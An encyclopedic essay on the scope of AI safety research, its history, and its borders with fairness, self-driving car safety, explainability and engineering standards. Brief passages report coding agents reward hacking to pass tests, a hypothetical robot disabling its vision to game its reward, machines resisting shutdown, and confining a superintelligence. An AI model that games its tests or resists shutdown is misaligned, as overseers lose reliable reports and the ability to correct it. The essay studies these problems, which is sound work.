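# Where AI safety research ends: its borders with algorithmic bias, self-driving car safety and explainability

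## Four kinds of research and why the line between them matters

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. Universities, AI companies, charities and government institutes all do work they call AI safety, but they disagree about what the term covers. Some researchers use it only for work on catastrophes that very capable systems might cause. Others take their idea of safety from the engineers who build cars and machinery, and still others include any work that reduces harm from AI.

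The disagreement is easiest to see at the edges of AI safety research, where three other fields also deal with AI systems that go wrong. Fairness research measures, explains and tries to reduce unjust differences in how algorithms treat groups of people. Safety engineers who work on self-driving cars look for hazards in how the cars behave and try to reduce the risk. Explainability research develops methods that give people reasons for a model's output. Whether any of this counts as AI safety research depends on the definition, which also affects who gets funded and listened to.

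### AI safety research

Many of the failures that AI safety researchers study begin with a slightly wrong goal. Developers can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they train it towards a proxy objective, a measurable goal that they hope will keep matching what they want. When it doesn't, the system can score well and still do the wrong thing.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision, are one example. Developers mostly reward the underlying models for passing automated tests, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, but the customer wants a program that works. *SpecBench* (2026) is a benchmark that measures the gap between passing tests and producing a working program. Each task has a written description of the program, a set of visible tests that try its features one at a time, and a set of hidden tests that combine those features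 as real use would. An agent that had built the program properly would pass both sets. The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. *Coding or Cheating?* reports a more direct form of this behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. On hard problems, leading models tended to get hold of the answer instead of working it out.

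Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it slightly more broadly, as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Including people beyond the designers and users matters because a hiring program can do exactly what the employer asked and still treat applicants unfairly.

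Most of this work now concerns general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, which can write text and code and answer questions on many subjects. Developers can list most of the ways a single-task system, such as one that ranks search results or plays chess, might fail, but they usually cannot do this for a general-purpose model because they do not know what people will use it for.

AI safety researchers work in several kinds of institution. To collect the field's papers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used a list of 35 laboratories and some individual authors. The list includes companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta), non-profits such as Redwood Research, the university-based Center for Human-Compatible AI and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences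 between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,182 as safety papers, of which 97.1% appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing and the other 63 at the three conferences on ethics and society. The count covers only work on highly capable systems, so it leaves out much that other people would call safety. It also leaves out work published outside conferences, for instance on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss theory and technical results.

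### Fairness research

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female, and found that accuracy varied with the combination of gender and skin colour. A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a health-care algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients. Silva and Oduro place both studies among the empirical work that gave rise to AI ethics, a wider community whose work also covers accountability, transparency and privacy.

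Safety and ethics researchers tend to explain AI failures differently. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers often trace failures to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace them to a sociotechnical system that carries old inequities forward and enlarges them. Such a system includes the software and the people and institutions around it. On the ethics view, someone has to ask whose interests the objective represents, as well as whether the system serves it.

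Computer scientists do this work alongside social scientists and humanities scholars. Their best-known meeting is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), but about two thirds of the 4,226 ethics papers that Silva and Oduro identified appeared at general conferences rather than specialist ones. Fairness and discrimination was the largest topic, with 1,778 papers. About half of these dealt with allocation, meaning who gets the loan, the job or the treatment. Most of the rest dealt with social bias and how systems portray groups, and a smaller number dealt with services that work less well for some people than for others.

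### Self-driving car safety

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, released new driving software in August 2025. Some of its cars then began stopping for school buses with flashing red lights but driving on before the lights went off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, traces the fault to a feature that keeps the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A change in how the software predicted other road users' movements caused it to classify the waiting car as an obstruction and prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

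Waymo had updated the software by mid-November, but the problem continued. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, counts six vehicles that passed the same bus. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that by November the regulator was asking whether the remedy had worked at all, since most of the incidents came after it.

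Safety engineers have a settled vocabulary for such cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm here means physical or environmental harm and, increasingly, psychological harm. Another Waymo recall illustrates these terms. In 2026 NHTSA recorded that Waymo's software might let a car slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. The hazard is the flooded road combined with software that may enter it. Driving in is the hazardous event, and an injured passenger would be the harm. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. These changes lower the probability that a car meets deep water, even if the software handles water no better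 than before.

Limits of this kind also guard against distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the conditions in which people use it. A driving model trained only on dry streets may fail on wet ones. The same problem arises when a face-analysis program trained mostly on photographs of light-skinned people analyzes someone with darker skin.

Most self-driving car safety engineers work at companies, and they answer to outside bodies more directly than the other researchers do. Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on the software change and its Safety Board on the recall, and regulators and accident investigators then examined the results. Much of the record of this work is therefore in recall filings, investigation reports and technical standards, such as SAE International's scale of driving automation. A survey of conference papers will miss it.

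### Explainability research

Modern AI models learn from data, and even their developers often cannot say why a model produced a particular output. Explainability researchers study this problem. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. One method searches for a small change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. It might find that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income were 3,000 dollars higher. This result, called a counterfactual explanation, gives the applicant something to act on or grounds for a complaint, but very little information about how the model works.

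Older methods for explaining a model's output typically highlight the parts of an input, such as regions of a photograph, that affected the output most. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe its aim as a more complete causal account that would make a model's behaviour easier to predict and steer.

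Machine-learning researchers do most of the technical work on explainability and publish it at general conferences, but the subject doesn't fit into one category. Silva and Oduro group explanation of single-task and already deployed models with reliability, outside both safety and ethics. They count interpretability of highly capable models as safety, where it is the largest topic, with 761 papers. They put explanations for people affected by a decision under ethics, where they found 31 papers. An estimate of how much research there is on explaining AI would have to include all three categories.

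### What depends on the boundary

Sociologists have long argued that sorting research into categories has consequences beyond cataloguing. Thomas Gieryn (1983) observed in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* that philosophers had failed to agree on what separates science from other pursuits, yet people drew the line every day. Funding agencies supported physicists but not psychics, and journal editors rejected manuscripts as unscientific. He used the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists pick out certain characteristics of science to distinguish it from its rivals.

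One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, a lecturer at the Royal Institution in Victorian London who wanted more public support for science. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when competing with the clergy, but stressed its abstract theory when competing with engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs owed little to university men in the public's eyes. Gieryn found the same style wherever a profession wanted to expand into another's territory, shut out rivals as amateurs, or protect its independence by laying blame elsewhere, and he expected it to occur between disciplines and specialties within science too. He did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science really is both practical and theoretical. Likewise, a definition of AI safety can suit the people who propose it without being wrong.

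Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin their argument with the practical effects of a field's boundary. It shapes what researchers are expected to read, whom they work with, and how they judge one another's papers. A reviewer who thinks that bias lies outside AI safety can reject a paper on bias without finding any fault in it. The boundary also helps determine whom politicians treat as experts. These effects grow stronger once the fields on either side have their own conferences, departments and funding programmes.

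The report by Bengio and colleagues, written to inform policymakers, is a recent example. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition omits them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and refers readers to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel. As a result, bias researchers have a less direct route to the governments that read the report.

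### Words, communities and priorities

People who argue about the boundary often confuse three questions that can have different answers: what "AI safety" means, which researchers should form one community, and which harms deserve the most effort.

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether to call it a safety failure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and distinguishes it from security against attackers. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malfunction or malicious misuse. If someone tricks a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon, that is a safety failure by the glossary's definition, but it fits more naturally under security by the first definition. Definitions also affect statistics. Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers of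 purely safety and purely ethics papers, 2,874 and 2,959, while Silva and Oduro found about half as many safety papers as ethics papers. The two teams used somewhat different conferences and methods, but their results also differ because Roytburg and Miller count work on robustness and explainability as safety.

The question of community is whether research groups should share conferences and reviewers and form joint teams. Deciding what the term "AI safety" covers does not settle it. Cardiologists and oncologists both practise medicine, but hospitals give them separate departments. Similarly, someone could count research on bias as AI safety and still think it does better with its own journals, or could want the two groups to work together without caring what the work is called.

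In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence that might replace people as the apex intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. His claim ranks the dangers but leaves open whether research on bias counts as AI safety. The definition of risk doesn't settle the ranking either. Multiplying probability by severity gives a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same weight as one certain death, but people may reasonably object to this method, and they seldom agree on the probability for new technologies.

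The questions still influence one another in practice. If a funder pays for "AI safety" and interprets the term narrowly, that interpretation determines what it funds, perhaps without anyone having argued for those priorities. This is why Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the definition is worth a philosophical argument.

Three definitions of the field are in use. Under the engineering definition, safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. The narrow definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Catastrophic Conception, limits AI safety research to work that aims to prevent catastrophe from highly capable AI. The broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception, includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

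## How the scope of AI safety was first drawn, up to 2022

Researchers worried about both catastrophe and ordinary harm from machines long before anyone called the subject AI safety. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that machines able to think would at some stage take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should make sure its purpose is the one they really want. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had a more everyday worry. They thought society would reject autonomous software without a credible way to make it safe, so in 1994 they proposed that their colleagues formalize Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. People still disagree about whether the term "AI safety" first referred to catastrophe or to ordinary harm.

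### Friendly AI and safety engineering

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the problem "friendly AI" in 2001. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's interview *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, Luke Muehlhauser explains the term as a machine superintelligence that stably pursues humane values. Stability matters because a system that can rewrite its own code might lose its original goals.

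*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a handbook chapter, discusses the near future in its first section and safety in its second. The first section opens with the example of a bank whose algorithm recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The algorithm never sees the applicants' race, yet it approves fewer and fewer Black applicants. Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on catastrophic AI, had therefore written about algorithmic bias by 2011, but he and Bostrom treated bias and safety as separate parts of a larger subject, ethics.

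In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued for less work on machine ethics and proposed a new science of safety engineering instead. Many researchers at the time were trying to build machines that could make moral judgements. Yampolskiy objected that people don't agree on moral norms, so nobody could choose a correct code for the machines to follow.

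Yampolskiy drew his problems from computer security and from speculation about superintelligence, although the name suggests the work of engineers who certify cars and machinery. One problem was confinement, or keeping a very intelligent system from communicating with the outside world except through approved channels. He suggested asking such a system only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two equally promising cancer treatments, each of which would take three years to test, could ask which to test first. The system can answer with a single bit, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message, and the scientist could eventually find the answer without help. His grand challenge for the field was a safety mechanism that would still work after a machine had redesigned itself thousands of times.

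Yampolskiy also distinguished between kinds of AI research. He thought research on mail sorting or spellchecking was ethical and posed no existential risk. He considered research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to solve problems of every kind, dangerous enough for review boards to restrict. This is close to the narrow definition, although in the MIRI interview he compared safety engineering to product design, where the designer worries only about liability. Muehlhauser replied that such constraints might be enough for limited systems, but that fully autonomous machines would need the same goals as people. Yampolskiy agreed that his method would fail on fully autonomous machines and said nobody should build them.

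### The research priorities of 2015

In 2015 a much larger group set out a much wider programme. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) drew on suggestions from people at a conference on the future of AI to write *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which *AI Magazine* published in 2015. They wanted AI to be "robust and beneficial", and did not use "AI safety" as a heading. Their document was the basis for an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures.

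Self-driving cars appear throughout the half of the document on short-term priorities. The discussion of law imagines that they halve the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, and that their manufacturers receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The discussion of ethics asks how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near-certainty of expensive damage. The document also calls for engineers to be able to prove properties of the cars' software, and it treats the handover between automatic and human driving as a test-bed for research on human control.

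They thought engineering methods were necessary but insufficient because a proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still do harm if the assumptions are false, for instance because a road has conditions that nobody foresaw, or if the requirements are wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner that is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will meet its formal requirement perfectly by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again and again.

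The long-term half of the document applies the same four headings (verification, validity, security and control) to systems that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks. One new problem is that a machine with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off. Russell and colleagues thought a non-negligible chance of such systems was enough to justify some research, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

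The document gives far less attention to bias than to cars. It predicts that automation will widen differences in income, perhaps along lines of race, class and gender, and it lists privacy among the legal and ethical questions, but it has no heading for discrimination by algorithms. It treats self-driving cars and superintelligence as related parts of one programme and leaves out most of what became fairness research.

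### Accidents and the cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for machine-learning researchers who wanted experiments to run. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of real AI systems. They said that public discussions often called preventing such accidents "AI safety".

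An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates their five problems:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it disables its own vision and no longer finds any.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object.
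- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distribution shift.** It learned its job on factory floors and now uses the same harsh cleaning materials in an office.

The paper's discussion of side effects illustrates how hard these problems are. A designer could penalize the robot for every difference between the room's present and initial states, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything and would resist natural changes too. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly goes limp while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage.

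None of this requires a superintelligent machine, and Amodei and colleagues chose their examples accordingly. They wrote that people can discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios, which can lead to imprecise speculation. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the paper on Google's research blog, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". This approach had an audience among researchers. In *Transcript*, a Future of Life Institute podcast, Ariel Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researcher after researcher insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Much as Tyndall stressed different sides of science against different rivals, Amodei and colleagues stressed the side of AI safety that other machine learning researchers would respect. They also believed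 in this approach, expecting work on practical problems to help against both short-term and long-term risks.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) expresses strong support in its introduction for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but is itself about another class of problem, accidents in machine-learning systems. Fairness and privacy appear again near the end, in a list headed "Related Problems in Safety" that also includes transparency. The question listed under fairness is how to make sure that machine-learning systems don't discriminate, and the one under transparency is how people can understand what complicated systems are doing. According to the text above the list, many of these topics are closely related to accidents or overlap with them.

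Both sides of the later argument can find support in that heading, which places fairness within safety but outside the paper's five problems. The paper's definition of an accident doesn't clearly exclude fairness problems. When a face-analysis program fails on darker skin because of its training photographs, the harm is unintended and results from poor design. The paper's examples of distribution shift include a wrong medical diagnosis and a language model that produces offensive text. The authors seem to have left fairness out mainly because other people were already working on it.

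### Fairness research gets its own conference

Fairness researchers had been meeting since 2014, when one of the main machine learning conferences hosted a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in the field. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues cited six papers on fairness, including one on how hiring algorithms discriminate. The workshop's successor, a conference called FAT* (now FAccT), first met in New York in February 2018.

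Buolamwini and Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, their study of commercial face-analysis programs, at that first conference. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs they had collected of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy score would have hidden this difference because it averages over all the groups.

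Buolamwini and Gebru wanted face analysis to be fair, transparent and accountable, the three words in the conference's name. Under the broad definition of safety, they could also have correctly called a program that fails on a third of one group unsafe. But the people who built this field chose a vocabulary that gave "safety" no special place, while machine-learning researchers in a neighboring field were still settling what "AI safety" meant.

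### New names, from "AGI safety" to "ML safety"

Once "AI safety" could refer to the safety of a cleaning robot, researchers mainly concerned about catastrophe needed a more exact term. Some wrote of "AGI safety", as Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter did in the title of a 2018 literature review. Others preferred "alignment", a term that MIRI's Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein had introduced in a 2014 research agenda. The older usage also survived, for example in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which defines AI safety by the long-term risks of creating AGI. The paper names "Concrete Problems" as the field's landmark paper, although Amodei and colleagues had deliberately set such risks aside.

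Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, made the most careful attempt to distinguish "AI safety" from "existential safety". They defined existential safety as preventing human extinction, and wrote that "AI safety" should cover safety issues of any size that arise from the use of AI. A self-driving car that might kill a pedestrian therefore presents a safety problem but not an existential one. A solution to that problem could later matter to existential safety if it also works on more powerful systems, and could do harm if it fails on them but people trust it anyway.

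Critch and Krueger treated fairness, accountability and transparency differently. They wrote that people do not often consider many of these problems AI safety problems because they pose no immediate and direct risk to people's bodies or property. Their idea of safety therefore limits the kind of harm but not its scale, which brings it close to the engineering definition. They still thought that fairness could become a matter of survival, since badly governed AI might one day endanger everyone, just as badly governed institutions can endanger the public now. "Transparency and explainability" comes first among the 29 research directions they examined for their possible value in preventing extinction.

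To explain why a new name was necessary, Critch and Krueger reviewed five earlier research agendas, including one by Russell and colleagues and one by Amodei and colleagues, and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them. They suggested several reasons. Most work that might help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those, and the subject's origins in science fiction put some academics off. Their finding is slightly too strict for Russell and colleagues' 2015 agenda, which quotes a Stanford project on the danger that superintelligent systems could "threaten humanity", although the agenda is not organized around that danger.

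A year later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defined "ML safety" (machine-learning safety) as machine-learning research that aims to make the adoption of the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe events. The paper groups its problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both this paper and "Concrete Problems".

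Driving is the main example of robustness. A car has to recognize stop signs that are tilted or half hidden, but also ignore some, such as a sign printed on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but there are so many of them that even huge collections of driving data don't cover them all. The paper described this decades-old problem as a preview of the harder one of handling rare events in settings more complex than a road.

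Systemic safety extended the field from the model to the computer networks and institutions around it. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using machine learning to find security holes and to help leaders forecast events in a crisis. They reasoned that a reliable technology can still be dangerous if the institutions in charge of it make poor decisions. For example, nuclear weapons worked dependably during the Cold War, but misunderstandings and political turbulence led to several close calls. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that these additions widened the scope beyond that of "Concrete Problems".

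"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) leaves fairness, privacy, ethics and policy to a paragraph on related work. It strongly supports research on all four, in nearly the same words that Amodei and colleagues used in 2016, but sets them aside "for purposes of scope". Fairness also appears in the paper as one of the human values that a system might learn to pursue. Understanding what goes on inside a model, by contrast, had become more central. It was a related problem in 2016, but by 2021 the search for hidden functions and unexpected abilities was part of monitoring, one of the paper's four central problems.

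In 2022 the language-model researcher Sam Bowman posted a newcomers' guide to these names on the Alignment Forum. Under the heading "AI Safety/AI Alignment/AGI Safety/AI Existential Safety/AI X-Risk", he described a shared effort to keep AI progress from ending civilization. He wrote that "AI safety" was the most common name for this effort but an extremely vague one, and that many projects and funders using it had little to do with the effort he described.

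Bowman gave the FAccT community a separate entry, describing it as a neighbouring community that tries to reduce the harms of current and near-future AI and to spread the benefits. He thought that a small but real minority of the questions overlapped, and that much of the technical work in that community dealt with alignment. He attributed the tension between the two groups more to politics than to subject matter. FAccT researchers tended to be openly on the left and hostile to large technology companies, while safety researchers avoided contentious causes and looked for allies. One reason, he thought, was that regulation in the United States or Europe can do a lot about present harms there but cannot prevent a global catastrophe if a laboratory somewhere else carries on. He warned that his account reflected the people he happened to have met, and he belonged to one of the two groups.

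### Who used the term first

Later accounts of this history conflict. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, wrote that for most of the previous decade only a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term, and that people who worked on bias or surveillance had seen themselves as being in separate fields. In the same article, Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that academic researchers, and then trust and safety teams at technology companies, had first worked out what safe algorithmic systems involve. In her view this early work "always included a broad definition of safety", and a British government institute had tried to narrow that definition in 2023.

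The early papers fit Albergotti's account better, at least for the name. In 2013 Yampolskiy wrote of "AI safety research" as already under way. He described confining a superintelligent agent as one of its common themes, and suggested that advocacy by groups like Yudkowsky's institute might explain why the topic had begun to reach mainstream publications. But well before 2024, the small group Albergotti describes no longer determined what the term meant. From 2016 researchers at Google and OpenAI were using it for practical accidents, and by 2020 even Critch and Krueger, whose main concern was extinction, thought it should cover car crashes.

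Nelson's case is stronger if she meant the work rather than its name. Weld and Etzioni were writing about safe software agents in 1994, and Yampolskiy cited papers from 1998 onwards on making adaptive agents behave well. But none of that work was about bias, and the main agendas of 2016, 2020 and 2021 all set fairness aside. They also hardly mention trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and fraud on online platforms. The order of events is also a problem for her account, because Yampolskiy's version of the field was narrow, the versions of 2015 and 2016 were wider, and the people who still wanted the narrow meaning then had to find new terms for it.

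The linguist Emily Bender (2023), in *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, rejects the idea of a split between AI safety and AI ethics. In a passage that the website OODA Loop reproduced, she points out that a schism divides something that was once whole, so journalists who use the word imply that the two fields used to be one community. Bender and Nelson both object to a focus on catastrophe, but their histories are hard to reconcile, because if early AI safety had always included work on bias, there would have been a single community to split.

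Bender is right that AI ethics and AI safety began as separate communities. Fairness researchers were already holding their own workshop in 2015, when thousands of people signed a letter whose programme ran from unemployment to machines that resist being switched off. That letter and a 2011 book chapter covering both bias and superintelligence are the strongest evidence against her, but grouping topics together doesn't show that the people working on them formed one community. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas later described AI ethics and AI safety as "two overlapping communities", and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* describes a persistent divide between them. Both descriptions are consistent with separate origins, because groups that began separately can come to overlap, as Bowman found when he looked for shared questions in 2022.

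## The engineering definition of safety

Engineers agreed on a meaning for "safety" before either community existed. Writers of technical standards needed a definition that would work for consumer products, machinery and chemical plants alike. In 1990, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published the first edition of *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards*, which defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Whether something is safe therefore depends on how much risk people will accept and which kinds of harm they count.

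### Acceptable risk

The guide states that a product can only be relatively safe, because some risk always remains. It advises against using "safety" as an adjective, because readers may take it as a guarantee, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

Estimating the likelihood and severity of an injury is a scientific task, but deciding whether to accept that risk is a social judgement. The second edition of ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999) calls a risk tolerable if people accept it in a given context "based on the current values of society". Designers have to weigh the ideal of absolute safety against cost, usefulness and custom, and reconsider that balance when better technology makes a lower risk affordable.

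In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, adds that anyone who calls a risk unacceptable should say to whom, and in light of what other considerations. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. They could ask whether the benefits and risks are fairly shared, so questions of fairness can arise under the engineering definition even if unfair treatment doesn't count as a harm.

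The 1999 guide also describes how to reach a tolerable risk. Designers first work out who will use the product and how, including any reasonably foreseeable misuse. They list the hazards, estimate the risk to each group of users and judge whether it is tolerable, for instance by comparing similar products. If the risk is too high, they try first to design the hazard out, then to add protective devices, and last to warn users.

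The first step is difficult for general-purpose AI models because, as Habli points out, their developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. A company that builds a product on such a model may know the purpose, but it often lacks the access to the model and its data needed to estimate the risk.

### IEC 61508

The standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998, turns these ideas into requirements for the electrical, electronic and software-based systems that people rely on to prevent accidents. Its current volume of definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), lists the 1999 guide as an indispensable reference. More specialized standards for machinery, nuclear plants and cars build on IEC 61508.

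Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that has to open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent the vessel from bursting. Engineers call this a safety function, and they also have to decide how dependable it must be.

If an accident would kill one person about every 10 years without any protection, a safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would lower this to one death in about 800 years. The function reduces the risk entirely by making the accident rarer, since the harm is just as severe when it happens. The standard sorts safety functions into four "safety integrity levels". Level 1 reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and the factor rises tenfold with each level, up to 100,000 at level 4.

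Such figures suit hardware that wears out, because engineers can measure how often it fails. But software errors and mistaken specifications are systematic failures, built into the design, and IEC 61508 acknowledges that engineers generally cannot calculate their probability. It therefore lets them claim that a safety function has met its target if they have followed all the required practices for avoiding and controlling such faults.

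Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems and found that the primary cause of 44% of them was a systematic failure in the specification, where engineers had asked for the wrong thing or left something out. AI safety researchers worry about similar errors in proxy objectives. Training makes the problem harder because nobody writes down the rules that a trained model follows.

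According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 applies directly to one class of AI algorithms, and to a second class only with extra requirements from another document. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### The harms that count

The 1990 guide counted physical injury and damage to health or property as harm. The 1999 edition added damage to the environment. The 2014 edition, which the drilling-industry glossary IADC Lexicon quotes under *Harm*, dropped the word "physical" before "injury".

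Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, write that safety engineers have concentrated on direct and immediate harm, such as deaths, burns, broken bones and severe psychological trauma. They also study less obvious causes of accidents, such as a cockpit display that gives a pilot so much information that he reacts too late. Injustice was at most a secondary concern.

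The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows the same division for AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI systems. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, with separate entries for safety and fairness. The other five are validity and reliability, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, and privacy protection.

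This chapter calls a system safe if it does not, under defined conditions, endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". Discrimination comes under fairness, so a hiring program that rejects qualified women could be safe but unfair. The reasons for a model's output come under explainability. Work on self-driving cars fits most naturally under safety, where NIST tells developers to learn from transportation and health care.

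NIST's chapter calls a highly secure but unfair system undesirable, although its entry on safety gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death. Separate entries also help an organization see conflicts between its aims. For example, when data are scarce, a technique that protects privacy can make a model less accurate, which may affect fairness.

They also let a government change its policy on one characteristic without changing its policy on another. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These instructions concern fairness much more than safety as NIST defines it. NIST is preparing a revised version of the framework.

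### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has come to mean more in discussions of AI than it does in engineering. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to describe how the meanings of words about harm gradually widen. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant a child repeatedly and deliberately attacking someone less powerful. The word later came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online, which Haslam called horizontal creep. It also came to cover milder behaviour, such as single or unintended acts, which he called vertical creep.

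Fearnley and Habli find two main cases of horizontal creep in AI safety. The first is systemic injustice. Britain's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, asked the British government in 2023 for an "expansive" definition. It classed both discriminatory hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes as accidental harms from systems that fail or behave unexpectedly.

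The second case is existential risk, which Fearnley and Habli class as a new kind of harm because it includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value, as well as death.

Vertical creep has extended the meaning of safety to include milder effects on mental health. The engineering definition already covered trauma, but not loneliness or low mood. Some researchers now propose testing how chatbots affect users' emotional wellbeing, and some include offensive language in safety benchmarks. Fearnley and Habli attribute part of this change to concern for vulnerable people. A conversation that mildly upsets most users could seriously harm someone who is already depressed, and a chatbot that adapts to its user may make this more likely.

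Under the engineering definition, self-driving cars are the central case of AI safety, and algorithmic bias and human extinction are both later additions. Even so, people who want the field to concentrate on catastrophe often treat only bias as an outside topic.

This history concerns the word "safety", and the term "AI safety" developed differently. Yampolskiy was already writing about how to confine a superintelligence when he proposed AI safety engineering in 2013. Fearnley and Habli attribute the wider meaning of "safety" mainly to advances in AI. That explains concerns about chatbots and loneliness much better than concerns about extinction, which people discussed long before anyone could build the systems that might cause it. The guide's later editions show that engineers had also begun to widen their own definition before modern chatbots existed.

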